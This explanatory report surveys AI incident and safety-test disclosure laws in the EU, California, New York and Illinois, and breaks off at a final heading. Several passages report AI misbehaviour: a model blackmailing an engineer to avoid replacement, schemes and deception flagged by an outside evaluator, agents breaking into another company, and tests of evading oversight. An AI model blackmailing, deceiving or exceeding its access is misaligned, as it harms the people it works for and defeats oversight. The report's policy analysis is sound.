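# Disclosure Duties for Frontier AI Incidents and Safety Tests Across Jurisdictions

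## The records and who can see them

Disclosure duties for frontier AI are laws that require the companies building the most capable AI models to share what they know about the dangers of those models. Some cover safety tests, and others cover incidents. A company may have to post a document on its website or send it to a public authority that keeps it confidential, but much of what the company knows falls under neither duty. At the end of 2026, the four most important sets of rules are the European Union's AI Act and the state laws of California, New York and Illinois.

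The state laws apply to frontier models, which are foundation models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. A foundation model is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on foundation models. The EU has its own category for the most capable general-purpose models, the "model with systemic risk".

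### Testing and the records it leaves

A foundation model learns its abilities from data rather than being programmed with them, so a developer has to test a new model to find out what it can do. Testers ask the model questions on subjects such as engineering pathogens and grade its answers against those of specialists. They give it software tools, tell it to break into a practice computer network, and count how often it succeeds. In red-teaming, people act as attackers and try to get the model past its safeguards. Other tests examine conduct more than skill, such as whether the model will mislead its developer or work around the software that monitors it.

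Testing usually begins before training has finished and continues until release. Developers often also test a version without safeguards to see what the model can do without them. During this period, the company's own staff may already be using the model every day. This internal use carries its own risks, because a model that can get around its developer's controls can do so before any customer has used it. After release, the developer watches for misuse and tests the model again when it changes the model substantially.

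Developers do most of this work themselves. Some also hire or invite outside evaluators, such as the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also examine models by agreement with developers, often before release. Giving an outsider access to a model for testing does not by itself oblige a developer to publish anything. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires publication when a developer "deploys" a model, and access given mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment. An unofficial copy of the law is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws.

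All this work produces evaluation records, which range from raw logs to the system card. The most basic are the raw logs, which are full transcripts of what the model wrote and did in each run, together with the scores and the output of any monitoring software. Staff use these to write a risk assessment, in which they judge whether the model could contribute to serious harm and whether the safeguards are good enough. They do this under the company's safety framework, a standing document that describes which abilities the company would consider dangerous and what it does if it finds them. When the model is released, the developer summarizes the tests and conclusions in a system card, which can run to hundreds of pages.

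The records also include incident reports and audit reports. Someone writes an incident report because something has gone wrong in a test, in internal use or while a customer is using the system. An audit report contains an outsider's findings on whether the company did what its framework and the law required.

### Three levels of disclosure

Each document has one of three levels of access. The developer may have to publish it, may have to file it confidentially with a regulator, or may be allowed to keep it private.

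Safety frameworks and system cards are public. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer, one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must post its safety framework on its website and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must post the new version with a justification within 30 days. A developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new frontier model. A system card can serve as this report if it contains the required information. A large developer's report must include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results.

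Incident reports go to a regulator in confidence. The recipient in California is the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. Its reporting form has to cover four things:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons why it qualifies as a "critical safety incident", the law's term for a reportable event
- a short and plain description
- whether the incident had to do with internal use

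Large developers send the same office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The office must allow only staff with a specific need to know to see it. The comparable EU document is the Model Report, which describes a model's risks and safeguards. Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, give this report to the European Commission's AI Office.

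Public-records laws, also called freedom-of-information laws, let anyone request documents that a public body holds, and the body must hand them over unless an exemption applies. They do not cover documents held only by a private company. All three states exempt incident reports and the summaries on internal use, so a journalist has no right under California's Public Records Act to obtain an incident report from the Office of Emergency Services. Every year from 1 January 2027, the office must give the Legislature and the governor a report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed.

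Raw logs and complete risk assessments stay with the company. The state laws call for summaries of the assessments but do not require developers to publish or routinely file the logs. Outsiders see this material when the company agrees, and on the company's terms. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research access for an investigation. According to Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site, OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had handled the incident.

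Audit reports span more than one level of access. Of the three states, only Illinois requires them, under its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, a large developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and the Attorney General. The unredacted report stays with the developer, which must keep it for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward.

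A single test can therefore produce records at every level. Suppose a large developer in California tests whether a new model could help someone release a pathogen. The transcripts and the full assessment stay inside the company. If its engineers use the model for some months before release and the company assesses the risks of that use, it sends a summary to the Office of Emergency Services. On the day of release, it publishes another summary in the system card. Documents that record the model's behavior more directly are available to fewer people, and even the regulator works mostly from the developer's summaries.

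### From voluntary promises to legal duties

Developers began publishing system cards and safety frameworks before they had any duty to do so. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks. California's Legislature acknowledged the practice in the opening findings of SB 53 but concluded that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains almost the same finding. Neither text gives figures or names a company that fell short, so the finding is better read as the lawmakers' reason for acting than as a measurement of how the voluntary system performed.

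California's first attempt at a law, Senate Bill 1047, went well beyond disclosure. Under State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, frontier companies would have had to assess whether their models could kill large numbers of people or disable public infrastructure. They would also have needed a kill switch and a yearly outside audit of their safety practices, according to Mission Local. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical", and OpenAI's leadership also opposed it. Newsom vetoed it in late September 2024. One former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would, "very roughly", have brought state AI policy forward by two years. Newsom's office replied that he had since signed SB 53, which its drafters designed to be updated as threats change.

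After the veto in California, Newsom convened a group of experts to work out a policy for frontier models, according to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the later bill. The EU acted before California did, and the AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, including extra safety and reporting duties for models with systemic risk.

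Newsom signed SB 53, also Wiener's bill, on 29 September 2025. It was the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States, according to *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an alert from the law firm Goodwin, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 53 dropped the earlier bill's kill switch and compulsory audits but kept the duties to publish and report, along with protection for employees who raise concerns.

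The idea behind this design came from the governor's expert group, whose report called it "trust but verify". As Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the state trusts the companies, which have much of the technical expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them. Public bodies then get the means to check the companies' claims. The hope is that a few years of such evidence will let lawmakers write better rules than they could now. Singer and colleagues are sympathetic to the law, and some of them have since taken jobs at Anthropic and at the Office of Emergency Services. Even so, they conclude that California must strengthen its arrangements for evaluating models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

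New York took longer to settle its text. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating changes with lawmakers. The amendment containing those changes replaced the substance of the original with a text much closer to California's. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

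Illinois followed within months, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law made Illinois the first state to mandate independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California had dropped that idea with SB 1047. The Illinois law takes effect on the same day as New York's, but the duties to publish a safety framework and to commission audits begin on 1 January 2028.

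Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), another law firm's alert, describes the three state laws as a national standard in practice, because developers will offer their models in these states as well as everywhere else. That may prove right, though as of December 2026 only California's law is in force. Congress could still intervene. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists a year of federal attempts to override state AI laws, including an executive order of December 2025, but none was a statute. The proposed FRONTIER Act would limit what states may demand of developers, but its sponsors are still rewriting it. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that there was still no comprehensive federal law on AI at the start of December.

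| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Authority in charge |
|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Applies since 2 August 2025 | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| California: Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | In force since 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York: RAISE Act, as amended | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 | A new office within the Department of Financial Services |
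| Illinois: Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the Attorney General |

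## Which developers and models are covered

The three state laws apply to a company only if it has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. Most of its duties then depend on two thresholds, 10^26 computing operations for the model and $500 million in yearly revenue for the company. The EU has a lower computing threshold and no revenue test, and the European Commission can include models below the threshold or exclude models above it.

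### Computing power and revenue in the state laws

A computing operation is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer. New York and Illinois count the same way. A developer therefore cannot stay below the threshold by ending the first run early and finishing the training later.

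A company can become a frontier developer before its model reaches the computing threshold. California's definition includes anyone who has started training and "intends to use" enough computing power, and New York's has the same wording. A frontier model, however, is defined as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Read literally, these definitions make a company a frontier developer on the first day of a very large run, but it has no frontier model until the run passes the threshold. Since the duty to report incidents concerns frontier models, it is unclear whether an incident halfway through training would count.

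A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that have the same owner. Revenue from outside AI counts, so a small frontier developer owned by a large retailer would qualify as large. A developer whose combined revenue passes $500 million for the first time in 2027 becomes large on 1 January 2028.

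Every frontier developer owes a transparency report, but a smaller developer's can be very short. It needs only the following:

- the developer's website and a way to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages and types of output that the model supports
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on use

None of this concerns safety tests. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

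Only large frontier developers must produce the safety framework and the summaries of risk assessments and, in Illinois, undergo the yearly audit. New York and Illinois also require them to register. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which gave the RAISE Act its final form, requires a large developer to file a statement naming its owners and contacts, renew it every two years or sooner if the details change, and pay a share of what the law costs to run. Illinois requires yearly renewal. Both states will publish a list of the developers that have filed, so the public will be able to see which companies accept that they are large frontier developers. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must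 register before 1 January.

The revenue threshold also affects enforcement. In both New York and Illinois, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but only from a large frontier developer. Smaller developers must also report incidents, but they don't face this penalty if they fail to do so.

### Location, universities and open-weight models

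New York's law applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Being based elsewhere does not exempt a company (National Law Review, 2026), and a model that New Yorkers can use through a website is at least partly deployed there. Buying an ordinary AI product does not make a business a developer.

California's law has no such clause, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. MultiState suggests that the clause could help New York in court. Under the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine, US courts can strike down state laws that interfere too much with trade between states, and a law limited to models with some connection to New York is easier to defend. Illinois's law falls between the two. Its registration duty applies to large developers that develop, deploy or operate a frontier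 model at least partly in the state, but its publication and incident duties have no similar limit.

New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state, as well as the research computing consortium Empire AI, to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. The exemption does not cover universities in other states or companies that professors start to sell their models. California and Illinois have no academic exemption, although in Illinois, giving outsiders a model mainly for research does not count as deployment. New York and Illinois define a "person" as an individual or a nongovernmental organisation, so a government agency that trained its own frontier model would have no duties under either law.

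None of the three laws exempts open-weight models. Developers release these models by publishing their weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. The state laws define deployment as making a model available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which fits such a release well. Coverage still depends on whether training took more than 10^26 operations.

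### The EU's threshold and its exceptions

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations meets this test, a tenth of the American figure. Under the Act's preamble, the total also includes the computing power a developer uses to generate artificial training data, which the state definitions do not mention.

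The provider, the EU's term for the company that puts a model on the market, must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that the model does not present systemic risk despite meeting the threshold, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, based on factors such as the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. In the EU, computing power therefore creates a presumption of systemic risk that evidence can overturn, whereas in the three states it is part of the definition.

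The Act applies to providers that put a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Providers outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded its model from the EU market and another company builds the model into a product and sells it there, the second company becomes the provider.

The EU exempts open models from some duties, but only if they fall below the level of systemic risk. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes its weights and information about its design and use, does not have to prepare the usual technical documentation. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Under the guidelines, it also may not charge for the model. An open model with systemic risk is not exempt from the Act's safety and reporting duties.

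The guidelines also treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 x 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. The guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the Act, but they do not bind the courts.

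### Four invented developers

Suppose that four companies offer their models in all three states and the EU, and that every state duty has taken effect.

The large US firm has trained a model with 3 x 10^26 operations and had $20 billion in revenue last year, so it is over every threshold. It owes the full set of duties in each state, and the EU presumes its model has systemic risk.

The start-up trained its model with 2 x 10^26 operations and had $80 million in revenue. It is a frontier developer in all three states but not a large one, so it must publish the short transparency report and report critical safety incidents. The EU disregards revenue when classifying the model. Because training took more than 10^25 operations, the start-up must test the model for systemic risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents, as the large US firm must.

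The open-weight developer is based outside both the United States and the EU. It trained its model with 5 x 10^25 operations, half the state threshold, so it has no duties in California, New York or Illinois, however much it earns. The model is at five times the EU threshold, and publishing the weights does not reduce the developer's duties there. The developer could argue that its model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Unless the Commission agrees, the developer must comply in full and appoint a representative in the EU.

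The fine-tuner adapts the large US firm's model for hospitals, using 10^24 operations. In the EU, it would become the provider only if it used more than 10^26 operations, a third of the 3 x 10^26 used to train the original model. It used one per cent of that limit. If it could not know or estimate the original figure, the limit would be 3.3 x 10^24, and it would still be below it. A company that used 5 x 10^24 operations would be a provider only if it could not know or estimate the original figure.

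The state laws are harder to apply to the fine-tuner. The adapted model arguably counts as a frontier model, because the total includes the original training run. But California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations, and the fine-tuner has used a hundredth of that. Illinois instead covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and those specifications include the original run, so a strict reader could conclude that the fine-tuner qualifies. Lawmakers probably didn't intend this, since Davis Wright Tremaine finds that the Illinois definitions closely track those of the other two states. Still, the National Law Review advises companies that fine-tune models to assess their position carefully, even under New York's clearer wording.

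| Duty | Large US firm | Start-up | Open-weight developer | Fine-tuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short transparency report (all three states) | Yes | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Critical safety incident reports (all three states) | Yes | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Safety framework and risk summaries (all three states) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Registration (New York and Illinois) | Yes | No | No | No |
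| Yearly outside audit (Illinois) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Testing and incident reports for systemic risk (EU) | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the Commission accepts its objection | No |

The table assumes that the fine-tuner's revenue is below the threshold. If the adapted model caused an incident in a hospital, the states would probably learn of it from a developer only if the incident also concerned the large US firm's own model.

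### Are computing power and revenue good proxies for danger?

The laws are meant to deal with dangerous models, but neither number measures danger. The best argument for using computing power is that developers have to budget for it before they start training, so they can tell in advance whether the laws will apply. Tests for dangerous abilities come later, and their results depend partly on how hard the testers try. More computing power has also tended to produce more capable models, which makes the threshold a reasonable first filter.

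The argument for the revenue threshold is that it spares small firms. California's Legislature wrote in its findings that it wanted to address the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A company with $20 billion in revenue can afford a team to write risk assessments, and its accounts show whether it exceeds the threshold. In the same findings, the Legislature acknowledged that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be needed.

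A fixed computing threshold becomes less accurate at identifying the most capable models over time. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a model below 10^26 operations can match an older one above it. Cheaper chips also let more companies pass the threshold with models that are no longer among the best. The total leaves out the computing power a model uses when it answers, although many models do better on hard problems with more of it.

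Distillation is a more direct way around the threshold. A developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, and the small model gains much of the large one's ability at a fraction of the cost. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the first version of the act covered distilled models that had cost more than $5 million in computing power, as well as models above 10^26 operations that had cost more than $100 million. The final version leaves distilled models out. A company that distils its own frontier model remains a frontier developer because of the original, but it does not have to publish a transparency report for the small one. California and Illinois encourage, but do not require, developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold.

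Revenue is the weaker proxy for risk, because low sales don't make a company's model safer. A laboratory could raise several billion dollars from investors, train a model with 10^27 operations and use it only for its own research. Unless its affiliates had high revenue, it would not be a large developer, so the states would not require it to provide a safety framework or summaries of the risks of internal use. It would not need to provide a transparency report either, because it had not deployed the model. The only record it would have to send is a report of a critical safety incident, and if it failed to send one, the attorney general in New York or Illinois could not seek the civil penalty.

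New York's original test would have covered this laboratory in full, since it defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for frontier models. The 2026 amendment replaced that test with California's revenue threshold, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. This simplified compliance for companies that operate in both states, but New York, like California, now doesn't fully cover developers that spend heavily on training but have little revenue. A test that a developer could meet through either revenue or training spending would close most of this gap and still exempt small firms.

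California narrowed its coverage late in the process. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes made to the bill to meet opponents' concerns. The changes raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, removed foundation models below the computing threshold, and eliminated the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers.

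A yearly review replaced that power. By 1 January 2027 and every year after, California's Department of Technology must advise the Legislature on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Under the text in AGORA, the department must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and consult academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies. It must also weigh whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A threshold based on computing power makes it easier for developers to tell in advance whether they are covered, but outsiders cannot check a figure that a company keeps private.

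The department can only recommend changes, so if it concluded that 10^26 was too high, or that revenue was the wrong measure, the definitions would stay the same until the Legislature amended them. New York's and Illinois's agencies can also propose changes to their laws in yearly reports, which begin in 2028 and 2029. The European Commission, however, can change the AI Act's 10^25 threshold itself, subject to objections from the European Parliament and the member states.

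## What must be disclosed about safety testing

The three state laws require large frontier developers to report on their safety testing, but leave them much freedom over what to include. The EU's Model Report is much more detailed, but it goes to the AI Office, and the public sees at most a summary.

### The safety framework

A company writes its safety framework before it runs any particular test. The law passed by the California Legislature lists ten subjects that the framework must address:

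- how the developer uses national, international and industry standards
- the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how the developer assesses whether a model has reached them
- the safeguards it applies in response to the results
- how it reviews the tests and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- how it uses outsiders to assess the risks and the safeguards
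- when it updates the framework, and how it decides that a changed model needs a new transparency report
- how it protects the weights of unreleased models against theft and tampering
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
- how its management makes sure that staff follow the framework
- how it handles catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight

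New York and Illinois have the same list. All three states require companies to address certain subjects but let each company decide how. One developer could set its threshold for biological weapons at the point where a model helps a novice produce a known pathogen, and another at the point where a model helps experts design a new one. Both would have defined a threshold, but the second company could release a model that the first would hold back.

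Similarly, a developer must describe its approach to outside testing, but no state requires such testing. The developer also sets its own criteria for when a modified model needs a new report and explains them in its framework.

In California, a framework binds the company that writes it. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish the document, and the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation if the developer breaks its own rules. This gives companies a reason to promise less and to word their commitments vaguely, since it is harder to prove that a company broke a vague commitment.

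New York's wording is slightly stricter. California and Illinois require a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while the amendment published by the New York State Senate requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A company that operates in New York and either of the other states will probably write one framework to New York's standard. How much detail is enough will depend on the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new part of the Department of Financial Services. DIGIT can make rules, and may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks or to publish more than they must now.

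A new centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will give DIGIT scientific help in reviewing the frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The centre will also evaluate advanced AI systems independently. California's law does not provide for a comparable review of the frameworks' contents.

After its yearly review, a developer has to update its framework only "as appropriate". It has 30 days to publish a material change, so it could change the framework and release a model before telling the public. None of the laws defines a material change or forbids a company to weaken its framework. They also don't require it to keep the old version online, so readers may need a saved copy to compare the two.

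Illinois's delay of the framework duty until 2028 matters less than it might seem, because the same companies already owe a framework in California.

### The transparency report

Whereas the framework covers a developer's frontier models in general, the transparency report is about a single model. A substantially modified version of an old model needs its own report. Smaller developers can stop at the basic facts listed in the previous section, but a large developer must add summaries of four things:

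- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model under its framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- the other steps it took to follow the framework for this model

None of the laws defines "summary" or sets a minimum length. A developer might write: "We tested the model for its ability to help with weapons, carry out cyberattacks and evade control. It did not reach any of our thresholds. One outside organisation took part in the tests. Our safety committee approved the release." These four sentences touch on all four points. An attorney general might argue that they give too little detail, but the text of the law offers little guidance on how much more the developer must disclose. California and Illinois encourage developers to match or exceed the industry's best practice, but expressly do not require it.

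Existing system cards are far longer than the laws require, so for now the laws set a minimum for a practice that companies began voluntarily. That minimum would matter most if competition or cost led a company to shorten its cards. The company would still have to report on catastrophic risk, but it could drop almost everything else.

The duty also covers only assessments that the company makes under its framework. If a team discovers by chance that a model is good at persuading people to hand over their passwords, and the framework doesn't call for that test, the company need not include the finding in its report. The company still may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so it could not claim to have found nothing dangerous if it knew otherwise, but leaving out a finding is harder to challenge than making a false statement.

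The third summary covers only how far outsiders were involved. The law does not expressly require the developer to name them, publish their reports or mention any disagreement they had with the developer's conclusion.

Illinois also requires large developers to provide the summaries in a machine-readable form "to facilitate verification of model claims", according to the text on the Illinois General Assembly's website. Software can reliably extract the contents of a machine-readable file, such as a spreadsheet with one row per test. Researchers could then collect the results for many models and look for a developer that has changed its method or stopped reporting a test. But the Act does not prescribe a format or a common set of fields. If one company reports a success rate and another reports only "below threshold", software cannot compare the two results.

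It is also unclear when developers must start providing the machine-readable summaries. The duty to publish a transparency report has no delayed start, so it should apply from 1 January 2027, but the summaries concern assessments under a framework that Illinois does not require until 2028. A developer that already has a framework for California would be safest to provide the summaries from 1 January 2027.

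### Summaries of internal use

For models that a developer uses only internally, the states rely on the confidential summaries that large developers file. These summaries must cover "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use, so a developer that made no assessment would have nothing to summarize. The developer's published framework largely addresses this problem, because it must explain how the developer assesses the risks of internal use, and the developer must follow it. A regulator that received no summaries could compare their absence with the commitments in the framework. Illinois law will not provide this check during 2027.

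The states differ on who controls the timetable. In California, a developer can replace the three-month schedule with another reasonable one by informing the Office of Emergency Services in writing. New York and Illinois also allow a different schedule, but only if the regulator agrees. New York's Department of Financial Services has set the normal deadline at 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A summary for January to March 2027 would be due by 30 April.

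Three months is long enough for a developer to release a powerful new model to the public before New York receives the summary of its risk assessment. If the developer began using the model in the first week of January and assessed its risks that month, the state might not receive the summary until the end of April.

The laws do not list what the summary must contain, so it need not include the model's name, the number of employees who use it, the tools and systems it can reach, or what staff found when they monitored it. A regulator would want all of this to judge the risk. New York's DIGIT can try to fill the gap through rulemaking.

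Even within government, few people may see the summaries. New York lets DIGIT pass them to other government bodies and requires it to consider sending them to the Attorney General. The parallel clauses in California and Illinois mention incident reports but not internal-use summaries. California's yearly report to the Legislature also covers only incidents, so it may not give lawmakers even anonymized information about internal use. New York's report can include anything DIGIT considers relevant to frontier model safety.

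### Registration and ownership

Large developers file a statement in New York that lists the names under which they do business, their main address, their offices in the state, and three people who can answer the regulator's questions. The statement includes nothing about their tests.

The ownership rules depend on whether the company is publicly traded. A private company must name everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it, and everyone who did so in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the statement must name only those who own 50 per cent or more of the developer. For a subsidiary, that would usually mean the parent company. Illinois has the same ownership rules. In both states, the regulator can impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day a developer fails to file or to correct false information.

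Readers can use the public lists of filers to check whether each listed company has posted a framework, and to ask why any company that has released a frontier model isn't listed. The lists will omit contact details, and neither law makes clear whether they will include owners' names.

### The Model Report in the EU

The AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, including by attacking its safeguards, and to document the results. It does not require the provider to publish them. The detailed rules are in the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025.

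The chapter, like the state laws, starts with a safety framework. A signatory must give the AI Office access to the full text within five business days of confirming it. The signatory must then examine four risks for each model: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people on a large scale. The first three correspond closely to the states' definition of catastrophic risk, but the fourth has no equivalent in that definition. The signatory must also look for other systemic risks that the model might pose.

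The findings go in the Model Report, which the signatory must normally give the AI Office by the time it puts the model on the EU market. A signatory acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it immediately provides an interim version explaining why it considers the risks acceptable.

The full report has to contain much more than a state transparency report:

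- **The model.** The signatory describes the model's architecture, abilities and tendencies, how it trained the model, how people will use it, and how it is supposed to behave.
- **The decision.** The signatory justifies in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, what safety margin it has left, and under what conditions the justification would no longer hold.
- **The evidence.** The signatory gives the results of its evaluations and explains how it carried them out, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.
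- **The safeguards.** The signatory describes its protections against misuse and against theft of the model, and their limits.
- **Outside evaluation.** The signatory provides any available reports from independent evaluators. If it used none, it has to justify that.

The samples are the most important difference from the American rules. From a score alone, a regulator learns only how often the model passed. With samples, the regulator can also see whether the questions were hard, the grading was fair and the model made a serious attempt. Because the selection is random, the signatory cannot send only its most reassuring examples. Still, if a model does something dangerous in one run out of a hundred, the five samples have about a 95 per cent chance of missing it. The AI Office can ask for more, and the signatory must include particular runs that materially affect the understanding of a risk.

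The signatory must update the report if it has good reason to think that its justification no longer holds, for example because a new tool makes the model much more capable. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The state laws, by contrast, don't require a developer to update its transparency report until it substantially modifies the model.

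The EU rules give the regulator more information than the state laws do, but they guarantee the public less. A signatory must publish summaries of its framework and Model Reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A published summary must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in general terms. The signatory need not publish a summary of a Model Report if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. The signatory first judges whether publication is necessary. California's duty has no such condition, and a large developer must publish its summaries every time it deploys a new frontier model.

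The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

A company that does not sign the Code is still subject to the Act. It doesn't have to write a Model Report in the Code's format, but it must show the Commission by other adequate means that it meets the same legal duties. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that the company compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the differences, and warns that it may receive more requests for information and for access to its models. The company must also keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request. The main practical difference is that the AI Office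 gets a signatory's evidence by about the time of release but may have to ask a non-signatory for it.

### Sorting the contents of a system card

Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, when California's law was in force and New York's and Illinois's were not. Anthropic's cards have covered much the same subjects since the one for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The table sorts these subjects and leaves out the particular findings for Opus 5.5. It assumes that the model exceeds both computing thresholds and that all three state laws apply.

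| Usual subject of an Anthropic card | State laws | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, intended uses and restrictions | Required in public | Intended uses required in the Model Report |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Public summary required | Full results required in the Model Report; public summary may be due |
| Tests of cyberattack skills | Public summary required if done under the framework | Full results required in the Model Report; public summary may be due |
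| Tests for deception, sabotage and evading oversight | Public summary required if done under the framework | Full results required in the Model Report; public summary may be due |
| Part played by outside evaluators | Extent of involvement required in public | Available reports required in the Model Report |
| Scores in mathematics, coding and other general skills | Voluntary | Description of abilities required in the Model Report; publication voluntary |
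| Political bias and everyday harmful requests | Voluntary | Voluntary unless the company identifies a systemic risk |
| Model welfare (whether the model might have interests that matter morally) | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The law now largely requires the cards' sections on dangerous abilities and evading control. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate framework for California that covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sabotage by a model, and loss of control. Anthropic treats its older Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The summary California requires has to cover only what a company assesses under its framework, so the subjects Anthropic included in its California framework determine much of what it must publish.

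Even on the required subjects, most of the detail is voluntary. For example, the card for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic published before any of these duties applied, describes a test set in an invented company. Anthropic gave the model emails showing that the engineer about to replace it was having an affair. In one version, the model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84 per cent of runs. A summary under the state laws could have left out both the scenario and the figure, and stated only that Anthropic had tested for harmful behavior and judged the risk acceptable.

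The same card disclosed that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had advised against releasing an early version of the model because it schemed and deceived too often. Anthropic included this advice voluntarily and wrote that it had since fixed a fault in that version. Today, the state laws would require a report to cover the extent of Apollo's involvement, but not its advice. Under the Code, the AI Office would receive Apollo's report if it was available.

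### What no law makes public

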